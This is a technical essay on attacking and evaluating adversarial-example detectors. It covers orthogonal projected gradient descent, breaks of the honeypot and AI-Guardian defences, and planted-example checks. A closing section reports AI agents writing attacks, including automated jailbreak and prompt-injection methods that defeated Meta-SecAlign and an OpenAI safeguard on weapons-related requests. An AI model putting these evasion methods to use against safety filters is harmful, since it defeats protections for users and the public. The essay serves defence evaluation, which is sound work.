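An attack can fail even when the total is low. Suppose λ is 1 and one altered image has L = 0.1 and g = −0.1. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of about 90%, the detector accepts the image, and the total is zero. A second image has L = 2 and g = −5. The wrong class has a probability of only 14%, but the total is −3, so minimizing the total favors this image. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste",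 because the attacker has used part of the permitted change on a detector he had already evaded.

Choosing a better λ may not help, because the best value can change during the search. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore attack only one layer at each step, targeting the classifier if it is still right and the detector otherwise.

This can stall too, if every step towards one aim cancels the previous step towards the other. Their remedy is to remove the conflicting part of each step. If a is the direction that helps most against the classifier and b the one that helps most against the detector, a step against the classifier follows

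a − (a · b / b · b) b

which is at right angles to b. For small steps, it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

Take a = (3, 1) and b = (−6, 2). Their sum is (−3, 3), whose dot product with a is −6, so a step in that direction makes the classifier more likely to be right. A step along a alone helps against the classifier, but its dot product with b is −16, so it makes detection more likely. The formula gives (0.6, 1.8), whose dot product is 3.6 with a and zero with b, so this step helps against the classifier without making detection more likely.

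Bryniarski and colleagues used this method on four detectors that no one had yet broken. In each case the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector did worse than random guessing. The attacks ran on one graphics card and took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet.

### The honeypot detector

One of the four was a detector that sets a trap for the attacker. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) train a classifier to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular faint pattern, such as a few small squares. This creates an easy route to the wrong class, and an attacker's search tends to find it before any natural weakness. The resulting image produces activations similar to those from the pattern, which the detector checks for. Some of the same researchers later built Neo.

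In the first tests, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from each of six attacks on four datasets, at a 5% false positive rate. The traps also seemed to prevent transfer. Attacks built on a network without traps reached the attacker's chosen class on the trapped network at most 3% of the time, although targeted attacks often transfer poorly anyway.

Shan and colleagues had also tested adaptive attackers, including one who minimised a weighted sum. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random clean image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Their lowest AUC was 0.76, against attackers who could make changes 6.3 times as large as the usual limit.

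Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tried the same kind of sum within the usual limit and brought the AUC down to 0.46. He could not explain why the designers' own attempt had failed. The weight was delicate: 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. He then alternated between the two aims and removed the conflicting part of each step against the classifier. The AUC fell to 0.02, and at a 10% false positive rate the detector caught nothing. (The formula in his note gives a right angle only when the two gradients have the same length. The version above works for any lengths.)

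The trap's activation pattern was secret, but Carlini estimated it by running ordinary attacks, which fell into the trap as intended, and averaging their activations. The attack took two and a half hours, starting from his first look at the code.

Before their paper appeared, Shan and colleagues changed the detector to compare a random 5% of the neurons, a selection the defender could change at any time. On MNIST, this reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the secret pattern from nearly 90% to about 40%. When they also used several traps per class, an attacker who had to estimate the pattern succeeded less than 40% of the time. They describe these results as preliminary.

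In 2021 Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the detector again, using the designers' trained models. Their description of the defence includes the random selection of neurons. On CIFAR-10, when the detector wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, every attack reached its chosen wrong class undetected, compared with the 2% the designers had reported. Even when the detector rejected half the clean images, 93% of the attacks succeeded. The designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector. The 40% figure came from MNIST, so the two studies don't show exactly how much the random selection helped.

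### Checking that an attack is strong enough

When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to tell. They plant a weakness in a copy of the defended network and see whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test image and create many random variants. Some stay close to it, and others lie exactly at the largest permitted distance.
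2. Keep all of the network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the close variants in one class and the distant ones in another.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. Every distant variant is then a successful adversarial example for the new network.
4. Run the original attack, and repeat the process for other images.

A good attack should nearly always succeed, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random changes, about as many as the attack takes steps. If random changes work about as well as the attack, either the attack is poor or the test is too easy.

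When the defense includes a detector, the planted examples must also evade it. But the detector may rarely flag images in the new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted test rules this out by reversing the detector's decision, so that the attack has to find images that the detector flags. An attack that passes both versions must be able to both evade the detector and trigger it.

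Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to 13 published defences whose original tests had overestimated their strength. The original attacks failed it in 11 cases. One defence by Sarkar and colleagues had a reported accuracy of 60% under attack, but the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the network's behaviour during the attack. Fixing this and running the attack for longer gave a perfect score on the check and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

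A detector by Yang and colleagues had a reported accuracy of 99%. The original attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one because it did not account for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote another attack that matched an attacked image's internal features to those of an ordinary image. This attack scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy to below 12%.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. In one case, the attack steered images away from the classifier's predicted label rather than away from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The check couldn't reveal this flaw because the planted network makes no mistakes on clean images. An attack can also be useful despite failing the check. The 2021 attack on the honeypot detector beat the defence but scored below 95% on the check, which suggests that an even stronger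 attack exists.

Other warning signs take less work to check for. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better, something is wrong with the white-box one. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that compares the two automatically, with a discrepancy threshold of 0.15. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on ready-made attack code without checking it. An evaluator can also use the ε/2 check described earlier to spot an implausible claim without running any attack.

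### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly every new defence was tested against an adaptive attacker, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened all of them using existing techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

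The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Often only one or two parts of a complicated defence mattered. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole system and adding complications only if it fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

They also recommend a "consistent" loss, one that improves only when the attack gets closer to working. For Sitatapatra's detector, the average activation would be a bad loss. Activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 have an average of 0.23, below the 0.28 ceiling that one of its keys sets, but the 0.5 still triggers the alarm. The sum of each activation's excess over the ceiling is better, since it reaches zero only when the alarm is silent. It also has a gradient wherever an activation is too high, unlike the alarm's yes-or-no output.

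If part of a defence is random, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws. If part of it has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real defence to get its output, then use a smooth approximation of that part to calculate the gradient. A defence that only makes gradients hard to calculate therefore gives little lasting protection.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone, even though the papers proposing them claimed that the combination worked best. If the attack used in training is too weak to find real adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

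### A test plan for a keyed guard and detector

To find out what each layer contributes, a tester needs four versions of the network: one with neither layer, one with only the guard, one with only the detector and one with both. Suppose an attack succeeds undetected 90% of the time with neither layer, 45% with only the guard and 30% with only the detector. The guard halves the rate and the detector cuts it to a third, so if they worked independently, the pair would let through 15%. A measured rate of 28% would mean that the two layers mostly stop the same attacks, while 5% would mean that each is especially good at stopping what the other misses. Shumailov and colleagues' results don't include a network with only the guard, so they can't be used for this calculation.

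The tester should also add two controls missing from those results. Training each version several times would measure chance variation, and testing pairs of networks that share a key would show whether the key itself blocks any attacks.

The attacker needs many surrogates. Carlini and Wagner's 32-copy attack and the Gmail test with 512 surrogates both used copies of the defence with different secrets. Experiments on keyed image classifiers suggest adding ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, since either can produce better attacks than keyed copies. Testing every possible surrogate takes too much computation, so *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked its defended models by white-box robustness and used the worst, the median and the best. A tester could choose keyed surrogates the same way.

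The search then looks for one image that fools all these surrogates without triggering any of their alarms, and removes conflicts between those two aims. The planted-example check is best run on the surrogates, where the tester can confirm that the search works. A failure against the target is evidence about the key only after the search has passed this check.

The main result should be the undetected success rate at a stated false positive rate, as Bryniarski and colleagues report it. At 5%, for example, this is the share of attacks that reach the chosen wrong class undetected when the detector flags 5% of clean images. A score of 94% is equally bad for a pair of layers whether 94% of the attacked images fool the classifier and none trigger the alarm, or all of them fool it and 6% trigger the alarm.

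A single number doesn't show how the attacker's success rate grows with effort. A tester could plot that rate against the number of surrogates, with a separate curve for each of several false positive rates. If a curve levels off, more surrogates won't help the attacker. If it is still rising at the largest number tested, the last point is only a lower limit on what an attacker with more surrogates could achieve. Queries, purchased devices and triggered alarms also need their own curves, because an attacker can often trade one for another.

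Alarms matter most when the defender acts on the first one. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests AI systems that use websites on a person's behalf against attackers who plant misleading pop-ups. The adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds to refine each attack. If a defence raises alarms, an attack counts as a success only when the system takes the harmful action before the first alarm. This rule would suit a bank vault, whose owner might investigate after one alarm. For an online service with cheap accounts, the average number of alarms per success is a more useful measure.

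### What a 1% false positive rate means in use

Attacks may be very rare among ordinary inputs. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks and the detector catches 90 of them. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
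| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

The table favors the detector because it holds the detection rate at 90% throughout. In practice, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. The published results for the honeypot detector and Neo mostly use a 5% false positive rate, so they are little help in predicting how either would perform at 0.01%.

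An AUC can hide this problem because it averages over every possible threshold. Suppose one detector scores 98% of attacks above every clean image, and another scores every attack above 98% of clean images but below the other 2%. Both have an AUC of at least 0.98, but at a 1% false positive rate the first catches at least 98% of attacks and the second catches none.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many clean inputs. If a detector flags none of n clean inputs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms, and the standard CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

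### A detector paper from October 2026

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) shows how much testing has improved since 2017 and what it still lacks. The
paper's detector uses a classifier's internal activations. When the classifier's owner replaces it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far adapt the detector to the new classifier instead of training another detector from scratch. All four attacks in the final tests target the classifier and the detector together. The researchers repeat every test with three random seeds and confirm that the attacks fool the classifier, whose accuracy falls to 9%.

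The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for one trained from scratch. At its fixed threshold, it classified 70.8% of images correctly. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its false positive rate and miss rate add up to about 58%, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean missing about 57% of attacks. The paper doesn't report the undetected success rate at a fixed false positive rate, so it is hard to say how much the detector would protect an owner.

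The attacks use a summed loss, with both weights fixed at 1. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe no search for better weights, no removal of conflicting gradients and no check with planted examples. One pattern in their results suggests that the attacks wasted some of their effort:

| Attack | Steps | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
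| Adaptive step sizes | 100 | 0.912 |

The longest search was the easiest to detect here, although a longer search should be at least as good at evading a detector. The attacks differ in other ways, and FGSM may have fooled the classifier less often, but the loss is a likely explanation. The attacker's reward for making the classifier more wrong can keep growing, while the reward for evading the detector approaches a limit. The extra steps may therefore have made the classifier more wrong on images it already misclassified, which made those images easier to detect.

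This doesn't show that the detector is weak, or that adapting it is worse than starting again. A stronger attack might lower both AUCs equally. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Judging by the honeypot detector, an expert would need a few hours to try alternating steps with projection.

### AI systems that write the attacks

Those few hours of work are starting to require less human effort. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) broke a defence without writing any of the code himself. He chose the approach and gave instructions, and GPT-4 wrote the programs. The defence's designers had claimed 98% accuracy under attack, but his attack reduced it to 8%.

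AI-Guardian is a keyed preventive layer. Before classifying an image, the server covers some of its pixels with a secret pattern. The network has learned to give shuffled labels when the pattern is present, and the server then reverses the shuffle. The key consists of which pixels the server covers, what it covers them with, and how the labels are shuffled. The attacker has the underlying network but can only query the protected version, which returns a score for each class.

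Carlini recovered the parts one at a time. If changing a pixel has no effect on the scores, the server must be covering that pixel. Checking every pixel of an MNIST image takes 785 queries. He recovered the shuffle without any queries, because the underlying network is unusually easy to push from each class towards its shuffled partner. He then used gradient descent to find the pattern that best fit the scores he already had. On all 100 networks with random keys, the method recovered every part correctly.

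Secret values are of little use if the system's answers reveal them. A query detector might have helped here, since the 785 queries are nearly identical images. But an attacker could probably make the images less similar, as Feng and colleagues did against Blacklight.

The designers had themselves reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of an image. A classifier could resist such attacks only by largely ignoring the middle of every picture, so the designers' attack was almost certainly faulty.

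Two years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could break defences without a person choosing the approach. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences, with their original, often untidy code. Another 24 come from a course on attacking defences and are much easier to read. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. The table combines results from the original paper and *AutoAdvExBench*'s later conference version:

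| Attacker | Published defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The agents worked through four stages: run the defence, make it possible to calculate gradients, try FGSM, then extend it to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences running and got usable gradients for 22. FGSM worked on 13 and the many-step attack on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it tried an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

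So a defence may have survived only because its code was awkward. A successful attack is better evidence, though Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned. The original agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

These models are now well behind the best available, and newer agents can devise new attacks as well as apply known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received more than 30 existing attack methods and a program that scored their results, then repeatedly devised, tested and revised new methods for attacking language models. They developed some of these on unrelated surrogate models, with random text as the target. Those methods then succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.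 Against an OpenAI safeguard model, the conference version of *Claudini* reports success on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while existing methods stayed below 50%.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) goes further by having many agents share notes while they search for such hidden instructions. Defenders have started using simpler versions of this method. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests its two layers with a second language model, which reads each reply and revises its next prompt.

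In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence requires its own attack. Each defence still does, but an AI agent can now read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *Claudini* argues that automated attack research should now be the minimum standard for testing a defence. That seems reasonable for any defence whose code runs on current software. The test costs a few dollars, and if the designer skips it, an attacker could run it first.

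Passing such a test is still weak evidence, and it becomes weaker as the agents improve. Anyone claiming robustness should therefore report which model attacked the defence, what tools it had and how much it could spend, so that others can repeat the test with a newer model. The tester should also confirm that the agent got the defence running and found the planted examples. Otherwise, the agent may have failed only because the code was hard to use.

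Writing attack code quickly removes only some of the obstacles to attacking a keyed pair. An agent can write a 32-copy attack in an afternoon, but someone still has to pay to train the surrogate copies, and the agent can't safely test images on the bank's own camera if the bank investigates every alarm. These obstacles last only as long as the copies are expensive to train and the attacker can't learn offline what will set off the alarm, so a test has to measure both.
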